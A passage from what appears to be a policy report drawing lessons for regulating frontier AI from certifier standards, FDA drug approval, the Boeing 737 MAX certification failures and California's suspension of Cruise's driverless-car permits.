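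AI also changes more often than most devices. Under the AI Act, a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment unless the developer planned and documented the change in the original assessment. The Commission wants a similar rule that would let device makers agree on changes in advance. This could work for a diagnostic program that is retrained on new scans each year. It would be harder to apply to a frontier model, because neither the developer nor the certifier can reliably predict what a new round of training will enable it to do.

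### Standards for the certifiers themselves

Accreditation bodies can judge certifiers against international standards such as ISO/IEC 17065, which covers organisations that certify products, processes and services. The standard requires certifiers to be impartial and competent, bars them from advising clients on the products they certify, and requires someone who did not carry out the evaluation to make the final decision. It still allows clients to choose and pay their certifier.

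A second group of standards concerns how companies manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, such as assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and correcting problems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Their auditors must, for example, know about AI and have enough time for each audit.

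A management certificate can be mistaken for evidence that a product is safe. TÜV Rheinland points out that it certified PIP's quality management system, as the law required, and never tested the implants. Similarly, a developer could have a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still release a dangerous model, because the certificate covers the organisation's procedures. A regulator could accept the certificate as evidence that a developer is well organised, but would need separate tests of the model and its safeguards.

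### Why the UK started with professional standards

The UK government considered accrediting AI assurance firms, certifying individual professionals, and certifying the methods they use. It judged accrediting firms premature and put professionals first, partly because there were few standards to accredit firms against and certifying methods could be slow and expensive. A comparable process in cybersecurity took six months to a year on average, and many companies avoided it because of the cost.

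Assurance firms also told the government that they struggled to find people who understood machine learning, law and risk management. They trained their own staff because suitable courses were scarce or expensive. The government planned for a consortium to draft the voluntary professional code in its first year. A certification or registration scheme for individuals would follow, possibly starting with auditors. The national accreditation body, UKAS, was running a pilot to accredit firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

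For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or know the field. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should certify auditors. Some worried that certification would not make audits more consistent or effective. Like Brundage and colleagues, Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialities.

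The UK's approach avoids the EU's mistake of tightening the rules before there were enough people to do the work. But a voluntary code cannot keep a bad auditor out of the market, and qualifications do not make an auditor independent, as Gujarat's experience showed. A regulator that needs audits soon could grant provisional accreditation for narrow tasks, such as testing a model's ability to help with cyber attacks, and review each auditor's first few audits before extending the accreditation.

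## Approval before sale: how drugs are licensed

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to persuade one government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whereas a European maker of heart valves can choose its certifier. The US system is an example of approval regulation, in which a company may not sell a product until a public authority approves it. The company must show that the drug is safe and that it works, and if the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market. Several politicians, researchers and heads of AI companies have proposed regulating frontier models in a similar way.

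### How companies came to bear the burden of proof

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, recounts how a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug killed more than 100 people after it went on sale in 1937. The manufacturer, the S.E. Massengill Company, had tested the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but no law required a test for toxicity, and it contained diethylene glycol, a poison. In 1938 Congress made companies send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but a company could start selling if the agency did not object within 60 days.

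In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence was weak and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide. At least 17 of the affected births were in the United States, where the firm had already given doctors more than two million tablets as an "experimental" drug, often without proper records.

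The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a drug, and gave the agency control over experiments on people. They also required companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug worked. This last requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, but many other drugs had little evidence that they worked. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 of them ineffective.

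### From the first human test to the pharmacy

After tests in the laboratory and on animals, a company asks the FDA for permission to start human trials. The agency has 30 days to respond. It can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk or the investigators are unqualified. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* also allow the agency to stop a later trial whose design is clearly too poor to meet its objectives. Holds are rare, and the agency more often suggests improvements.

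The trials have three phases, and each usually tests the drug on more people than the last. The table's pass rates come from *Step 3*, an FDA guide to the process, and its group sizes come from *Phases of an investigation*, the official text of the rules in the eCFR.

| Phase | Typical number of people | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 | Find a tolerable dose and its side effects | About 70% |
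| 2 | Up to several hundred | Look for signs that the drug works, and for common short-term risks | About 33% |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Compare benefits with risks | 25% to 30% |

Multiplied together, these rates mean that only about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. Most failures therefore happen while relatively few people are taking the drug.

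The company then submits its results, and FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists review them, usually aiming to finish within six or ten months. They can reanalyse the data and inspect factories. If they are not satisfied, the agency sends the company a letter listing what is missing.

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, such as treating high blood pressure in adults. The company may generally advertise it only for that use, but doctors may prescribe it for others. Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs were for unapproved uses, mostly with little scientific support. So even in medicine, approval for a stated use does not fully control how people use the product.

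### Conditions after approval

A trial of 3,000 people can easily miss a rare side effect. If none of them suffers it, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 of ten million users would suffer it. The FDA therefore attaches conditions to some approvals.

The FDA can approve a drug on the condition that its distribution is restricted. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, but only through registered doctors and pharmacies, with pregnancy tests for women who could have children. The agency can also require further studies after a drug goes on sale.

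Such studies are central to accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic. For serious diseases, the agency can approve a drug based on its effect on a stand-in measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way. The confirming trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to require that the confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

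The painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999, was a much worse failure. In a trial reported in 2000, patients taking it had about four times as many heart attacks as those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Its maker, Merck, suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. The FDA could not simply order a stronger warning, and took almost two years to negotiate one with Merck. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

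In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order new warnings, further studies and restricted distribution, but the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the agency's power still drops sharply once a product is on sale. A company awaiting approval loses money with every delay, so it has good reason to answer questions quickly. Once approved, it can keep selling while it delays. An AI regulator should therefore make its right to demand new tests and impose new limits a condition of the original approval.

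### Two kinds of mistake

A drug regulator can approve a harmful product or delay a good one. Let *p* be the probability that the product is harmful, *H* the loss from approving it if it is harmful, and *B* the loss from delaying it if it is good. The expected losses are:

- from approving now: *p* × *H*
- from delaying: (1 − *p*) × *B*

Suppose a new heart drug would save 1,000 lives in the coming year if it is good, but would kill 4,000 people before anyone noticed if it is harmful. Another year of trials would show which it is. If there is a 10% chance that the drug is harmful, approving it now leads to 400 expected deaths (0.1 × 4,000) and waiting leads to 900 (0.9 × 1,000), so the FDA should approve it. If the chance is 25%, approval leads to 1,000 expected deaths and waiting leads to 750, so the FDA should wait. The two options are equal when the probability of harm is *B* / (*B* +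 *H*), where *B* is the number of lives a good drug would save and *H* is the number of people a harmful one would kill. Here that probability is 20%.

The number of trials an agency requires involves the same trade-off. For decades the FDA normally expected two convincing trials, although a 1997 law let it accept one with supporting evidence. Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would now be the default. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. According to BioSpace's *It's Official*, they accepted that there are strong theoretical grounds for using a second trial to reduce false positives.

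Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck, and a good drug has a 90% chance of passing. If the FDA requires a drug to pass two trials, the useless drug's chance falls to about 0.06%. The good drug's chance also falls, to 81%, so the FDA would reject 19% of good drugs instead of 10%. Whether the second trial is worthwhile depends on how many useless drugs companies submit and how much harm those drugs do.

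Regulators get more blame for approving harmful products than for delaying useful ones. Patients injured by an approved drug can be identified, can sue and may prompt a congressional hearing, while those who die waiting for a drug usually never learn that it could have helped. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could find no congressional hearing on the agency's failure to approve a drug, although there had been many on its approvals. Officials who want to keep their jobs may therefore delay a drug even when delay is expected to do more harm than approval.

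Organised patients can push for faster approval, as AIDS activists did in the 1980s. For AI, the pressure might come mostly from developers, who know what a delay costs them and can afford lobbyists. The victims of a future catastrophe can't lobby for caution, because no one knows who they are until it happens. An AI regulator might therefore approve systems too quickly, at least until the first disaster.

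### What delay costs

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the cost of the 1962 reform. An average of about 41 new drugs a year reached the American market between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman predicted from earlier market trends how many would have appeared without the reform, and attributed nearly all of the fall to the new law. He then used sales and prices to estimate how much patients would have valued the missing drugs. He concluded that this loss far exceeded the savings from keeping ineffective drugs off the market, and that the net cost was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

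Critics objected that sales are a poor guide to a drug's value, because patients and doctors often cannot tell whether it works. That was the main reason for requiring trials. FDA officials also argued that most of the missing drugs were minor variations on existing ones. New drugs had become scarcer in Britain too, which had not passed the same law, but Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found in 1978 that research productivity had fallen considerably more in the United States than in Britain. The reform probably reduced innovation, though by less than Peltzman thought.

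In 1992 Congress tried to reduce delays without lowering the standard of evidence. Companies now pay the FDA a fee for each application, more than $4 million for a new drug with clinical data, and the FDA commits to deadlines for most reviews. According to *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), reviews averaged more than 29 months in 1992, while the median time to approval is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 for urgent ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees.

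Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster review had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even assuming it caused all the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, they put the loss at no more than about 56,000 years. But deadlines can cause mistakes. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn or to need serious safety warnings later. The FDA disputed some of their data, and they published corrections but stood by their conclusion.

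Fees also give companies influence. They fund about 65% of the FDA's work on drugs, according to a 2022 estimate that the AI Now Institute cites. The agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years and reports to companies on how it spends their money. The current fee law expires in September 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, so the agency has to avoid a complete break with the industry. An AI regulator could charge fees too, but Congress should set the amount and the goals so that the regulator doesn't have to bargain with developers.

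### The case for an FDA for AI

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke their licences. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the White House adviser Kevin Hassett suggested new models should go through a process until they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary review and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The MONITOR Act, a bill before Congress, would require approval before release.

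*Certified Safe* argues that frontier AI suits approval regulation because there are few models to review and their development already has clear stages. Its proposal borrows mainly from aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before starting a very large training run. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. Once the regulator had confirmed the results, the developer could release the model, subject to written conditions on its use.

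The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on interviews with 20 experts, proposes a system that would require approval for general-purpose models before they reach the market and separate approval for high-risk applications built on them. The institute judged these models at least as complex and novel as the riskiest medical devices. It also warned that the cost of compliance could favour large companies and that regulators might come to rely on developers for expertise.

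AI Now does not take a position on whether to create a new agency, but it identifies two advantages of the FDA's approach. The first is leverage over large technology companies, which can treat fines as a business expense but cannot ignore a regulator that controls their access to the market. The second is that companies learned much more about their drugs because they had to run trials before selling them. AI Now would make developers produce evidence of benefits as well as risks, because a regulator cannot judge whether a risk is worth taking if it has only the developer's claims about the benefits.

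### Where the comparison breaks down

Daniel Carpenter, a leading historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, and nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of its worst harms. Harms can spread far beyond the user, and many companies may help to build and run one system. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether, and think that better testing and experience with lighter regulation could make it more practical.

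Drug trials have endpoints that doctors agree on, such as deaths or heart attacks, but nobody can run a trial that counts AI catastrophes. Evaluators use stand-ins, such as whether a model helps novices with laboratory tasks, but no one has confirmed how well these predict real attacks. *Certified Safe* concedes that among the most troubling problems with its scheme is drawing up a complete list of safety requirements and designing experiments to prove each one is met.

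The size of the possible harm makes this worse. Suppose that delaying a good model for three months would cost $1 billion in lost benefits, while releasing a dangerous one would cause $500 billion of damage. Delay is then the better choice if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1/501, or about 0.2%. No existing test can distinguish a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from a 1% chance, although the first would favour release and the second delay. The result would depend mostly on who has the burden of proof. Developers could release almost nothing if they had to show that the risk was below 0.2%, while a regulator that had to show it was above that level could stop almost nothing.

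Under a more workable rule, the developer would present a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and the regulator would decide whether the evidence meets requirements it published beforehand. This would resemble accelerated approval, with stand-in tests before release and further evidence afterwards. Makena shows why the regulator must be able to withdraw approval quickly if the later evidence goes against it.

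The second difficulty is that a frontier model has more possible uses than its developer can list, from writing software to answering medical questions. AI Now therefore thinks that FDA-style review fits particular applications best, and that applying it to the underlying model is "potentially intractable". Guha and colleagues likewise found it hard to define licensing standards that do not depend on how people will use a model.

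Approving AI for specified uses would avoid part of this problem, and the FDA already approves some medical AI this way. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper considers how independently a device acts and how much a wrong answer matters, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The agency may also require some devices to show competence in their intended clinical tasks, much as clinicians do (PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026)).

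A hospital's diagnostic assistant could get this kind of approval, but the approval would not show whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. That risk comes from the model's general abilities, so somebody has to test those too. The Ada Lovelace Institute's two approvals would cover both the specific use and the general abilities. Unlike drug companies, AI developers can watch how customers use a model that runs on the developer's servers and block some unapproved uses. They lose this control if they publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, since anyone can then copy and modify the model.

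A third difference is that an AI model can be dangerous before release. The FDA's main power depends on a company wanting to market a drug, but an AI developer might use a dangerous model internally for months without selling it, or have the weights stolen. Drug law partly addresses this problem by requiring companies to get permission before human trials, a rule introduced after Americans took thalidomide that had not been approved for sale. The equivalent for AI would be a check before training or internal use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with a duty to notify the government of large training runs. As risks grew, developers might have to submit a safety case first, and eventually get permission. Since the model would not exist yet, a check before training could assess security and testing plans better than the model's abilities.

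A model that changes every week is as hard to approve as it is to audit or certify. Under the FDA's rules for changes in drug manufacturing, a company needs approval in advance for a major change, gives notice of a moderate one, and lists minor ones in an annual report. An AI regulator could similarly require a new approval after substantial retraining, notice before weakening a safeguard, and a simple log of routine changes. It would need to check some of the changes that companies describe as minor, because small changes can have large effects on a model's behaviour.

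Staged release would copy the most useful feature of drug trials. A developer could give a model first to a few dozen vetted testers, then to selected companies and then to the public, with a review between stages. Anthropic initially limited its Mythos model to a handful of partners because it was so good at finding security flaws. Staged release can expose common problems and gives software companies time to fix flaws in their products. But it offers less protection against harm that one user could cause alone, or that the model could cause during testing. It also fails once a developer has published the weights, because no regulator can recall every copy.

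A full drug-style review, like a year-long audit, would be too slow for most models. The FDA's 30-day check before human trials is a better guide to the speed an AI regulator would need. Even at that speed, the regulator would need a large staff. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, though this also covers food and much else, according to the AI Now Institute's *The Food and Drug Administration*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had about 30 staff in May 2026 and had received $30 million in total since 2024, Federal News Network reported. Even the FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs this November, after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Too few reviewers would cause the same delays and pressure for waivers as too few auditors.

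An American licensing law would also have to withstand legal challenges. Developers could argue that a model's output is speech and that requiring a licence to release it is censorship. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval process can include enough legal safeguards to be constitutional even if the First Amendment protects language models. AI Now says Congress should state the agency's powers explicitly, because courts have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute since 2024. A rule limited to measurable dangers, such as help with building weapons, would probably be easier to defend than a general power to decide which models are safe.

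## Restricting products already in use: the Boeing 737 MAX and Cruise's driverless cars

Approval before sale does not catch every fault, so a regulator also needs the power to restrict products already in use. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grounded Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. In both cases the company had failed to tell the regulator something important about safety. Boeing regained its permissions over several years, but Cruise never did.

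### How Boeing's employees certify its aircraft

An airliner needs three kinds of FAA certificate. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate approves the factory's system for building it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual plane matches the design and is safe to fly. The FAA has never had enough engineers to do all the checking itself, and since the 1950s the law has let it delegate some of the work.

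Since 2009 Boeing has run an internal unit that acts on the FAA's behalf. For each part of a new aircraft, Boeing and the FAA agree on a certification plan that lists the rules to satisfy and the tests or analyses that will show compliance. The FAA then decides whether to judge the evidence itself or leave that to the unit. When Boeing was developing the MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, whom Boeing chose, paid and promoted. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

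In principle, the FAA reviews the new or dangerous parts of an aircraft itself and delegates the routine work. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. But it relied heavily on Boeing to identify which parts were new or dangerous.

### What Boeing did not make clear about MCAS

The MAX was an update of a 1960s design, with larger engines mounted further forward that tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the plane meeting the air at too steep an angle.

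MCAS originally worked only at high speed, needed two different kinds of signal, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and removed the need for the second signal. One faulty sensor could now trigger it, and it could act again after the pilots had corrected it. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the low-speed change, but the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed was unaware of it.

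Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots of older 737s needed simulator sessions to fly the MAX. Boeing's chief technical pilot had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual when the FAA thought the system would operate only in rare high-speed conditions. Late in 2016 he discovered in a simulator that MCAS also operated at low speed, and he told a colleague in a message that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Neither told the FAA. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, but Boeing had admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots deceived the FAA.

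Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a misfiring MCAS within about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee later found that some of the employees who were supposed to act for the FAA knew about this result and did not report it.

### Two crashes and a late grounding

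On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta set off MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of an existing procedure for a malfunctioning tail stabilizer. That December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, because it expected pilots who had received the warning to handle the fault.

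On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and European regulators followed. The FAA at first said it had no basis for a grounding, and ordered one only on 13 March, after satellite data showed that the two crashed flights had followed similar paths. It had let the plane keep flying until there was evidence that the crashes shared a cause, while the other regulators wanted a shared cause ruled out first. Their approach was clearly better, because a new model had crashed twice within five months.

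Airlines had to park 387 planes. The FAA lifted the grounding order after 20 months, once Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once per event and never overpower the pilots. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots.

### What the reviews found and what Congress changed

The House committee's final report, in September 2020, blamed faulty engineering assumptions, secrecy among Boeing's managers and grossly inadequate FAA oversight. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

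A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments and never assessed the system as a whole. Indonesian investigators identified nine factors in the Lion Air crash, including an incorrectly calibrated sensor and mistakes by the airline, so Boeing and the FAA were not the only ones at fault.

A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was less critical, concluding in January 2020 that delegation was sound overall and should continue. This is compatible with the other findings, since most delegated work did not cause accidents. Delegation failed on MCAS because the FAA did not know enough to realize that it should keep that work.

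In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act:

- Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information about systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's input, and report later changes to them.
- The FAA must review a new critical feature, and the assumptions about how pilots will respond to it, before delegating work on it.
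- The FAA approves each person whom a manufacturer appoints to act for it, and managers may not interfere with that person's work.
- FAA officials may not earn bonuses for meeting a manufacturer's schedule.

The FAA has since done more of the certification work itself. When it approved the smaller MAX 7 in August, after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilot alerts and other critical areas. Its approval of the larger MAX 10 in October triggered new requirements for safety upgrades across the whole MAX fleet, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Congress had made those upgrades a condition of exempting the two models from a newer rule on cockpit alerts.

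An AI regulator will have to delegate too, since developers run most tests on their own models. It could copy the first rule almost word for word by requiring developers to report any change that lets a model take more actions without a person's approval. Giving the developer's safety testers a protected way to report to the regulator would also help, but the people who knew about the 2012 simulator test already had a duty to the FAA and still did not report it.

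### The production cap and the return of delegation

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an almost new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Boeing's workers had removed the panel in the factory and put it back without four bolts. The FAA grounded 171 similar planes for inspection, mostly for about three weeks, and limited Boeing's production to 38 MAX planes a month.

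A production cap suits a manufacturing fault because it lets airlines keep flying planes that have passed inspection and stops the manufacturer from rushing production. It also gives a company that wants to grow a reason to improve. This cap had little direct effect in its first year, when Boeing was struggling to build even the 38 planes a month it allowed. Once Boeing could build more, it needed the FAA's agreement to do so.

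The FAA raised the limit on 737 MAX production to 42 planes a month in October 2025, after inspectors reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). In May 2026 it backed an increase to 47, according to *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026). *737 MAX*, from the trade site AirInsight, says the FAA ended the fixed cap in March 2026 and now judges Boeing on its performance. Boeing's new assembly line must still pass an FAA audit before it can deliver planes, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

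The FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual planes, in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. In September 2025 it began a trial in which Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. Shepardson reported that over eight months the FAA found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks. The FAA gave Boeing back full authority in July 2026. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, the trial compared the company's checkers with independent ones, but it was a weaker test because Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and had reason to be careful.

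### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three main permits for driverless cars. The first allows testing with a trained driver who can take over, the second allows testing without one, and the third, a deployment permit, allows the company to offer the cars to the public. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Each company must define its "operational design domain", the conditions in which its cars can drive themselves, such as particular roads, speeds and weather.

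Under the 2018 rules, companies had to report crashes during testing. They also had to file a yearly report of "disengagements", when the technology failed or had to be switched off for safety. Neither duty applied to cars under a deployment permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The state therefore required less information once the cars began carrying the public. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, did require crash reports from every company.

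In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise sell driverless rides around the clock in San Francisco. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The state's DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It thought either step too drastic, so it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

### What Cruise left out

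On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crossing and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

The next morning Cruise briefed the DMV. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. CalMatters (2023) reported that Cruise insisted it had shown the full video several times, but that the California Highway Patrol, which was also at the meeting, supported the DMV's account.

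Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In a summary of the findings, Cruise said that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials. Cruise had planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably disrupted it in three meetings. The investigators found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

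In November 2024 Cruise made a more damaging admission to federal prosecutors, accepting responsibility for filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. NHTSA required a written description of events before, during and after a crash, and Cruise's report omitted the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the report then or in a follow-up ten days after the crash.

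The requirement for a written account made Cruise's omission punishable even though NHTSA had the video. An AI incident rule should also require developers to write an account and correct it if it is wrong or incomplete. Otherwise a developer could hand over millions of lines of logs and leave the regulator to find the important ones.

### The suspension and the end of Cruise

The California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, effective immediately. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could ask for a hearing within five days, and the DMV had to hold one within 21 days of the request, but the suspension would continue in the meantime. To get its permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems. The DMV noted in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*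 (2023) that Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million it paid the injured woman in a settlement, according to SFist (2024). The CPUC imposed its maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required regular reports and quarterly meetings. The criminal fine was $500,000.

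Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, and lost its chief executive and many other managers. General Motors, which had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension may not have been decisive. Even so, the case supports the AI Now Institute's point that control over market access gives a regulator more leverage than fines do.

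### California's rules in 2026

In April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules that give it options other than suspending a company's permit or asking it to accept limits voluntarily. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, area, roads, speed or hours, stop its cars driving in certain weather, or require a safety driver. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it has fixed the problem.

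Other changes affect what companies must prove and report:

- Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before moving to the next, and heavy ones 500,000. The company must also prepare a safety case, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).
- Crash reports now cover deployed cars as well as test cars. Companies must also report system failures, miles driven and each time a car gets stuck in traffic, but no longer disengagements.
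- Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
- Since July, police have been able to issue a company with a "notice of noncompliance" when its car breaks a traffic law. The rules set no fine for this, but repeated or serious violations can lead to restrictions or the loss of a permit, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

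The duty to report stuck cars addresses a problem that the DMV had mostly followed through social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars belonging to Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company, stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly paper. One emergency dispatcher waited on hold with Waymo for 53 minutes. Cars running the same software can all fail at once, as can copies of one AI model, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times.

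The new rules also allowed heavy driverless trucks on the roads. The Teamsters (2026), a union that represents truck drivers, sued the DMV in August, arguing that the agency had not properly studied the effects on jobs and safety.

On 11 November 2026, the DMV used its new powers to ban Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways but let them continue on other streets, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Three of the company's cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway, and a separate incident had involved Highway Patrol vehicles. Nobody was hurt. Waymo also paused freeway driving in other states. It still provides more than half a million trips a week.

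After similar incidents in May, Waymo had paused freeway trips, updated its software to fix the problem and resumed the trips in late July. The DMV now wants evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. An AI regulator should likewise test a developer's fix before ending a restriction. It should also be willing to act on near misses, which may be easier if it can impose something milder than a complete ban.

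### Equivalents for an AI model

When a model runs on the developer's own servers, most of these restrictions have a rough equivalent:

| Restriction | Example | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | All 737 MAX planes, 2019 | Shut the model down for everyone, including the developer's staff |
| Production cap | 38 MAX planes a month | Limit the number of users or the computing power that runs the model |
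| Return to an earlier stage | Cruise limited to testing with safety drivers | Limit access to vetted testers, or require a person to approve each action |
| Limits on place or speed | Waymo barred from freeways | Block certain functions, or cut the model's access to the internet and other tools |
| Loss of delegated powers | FAA issues Boeing's airworthiness certificates | Outside testers replace the developer's own in release decisions |

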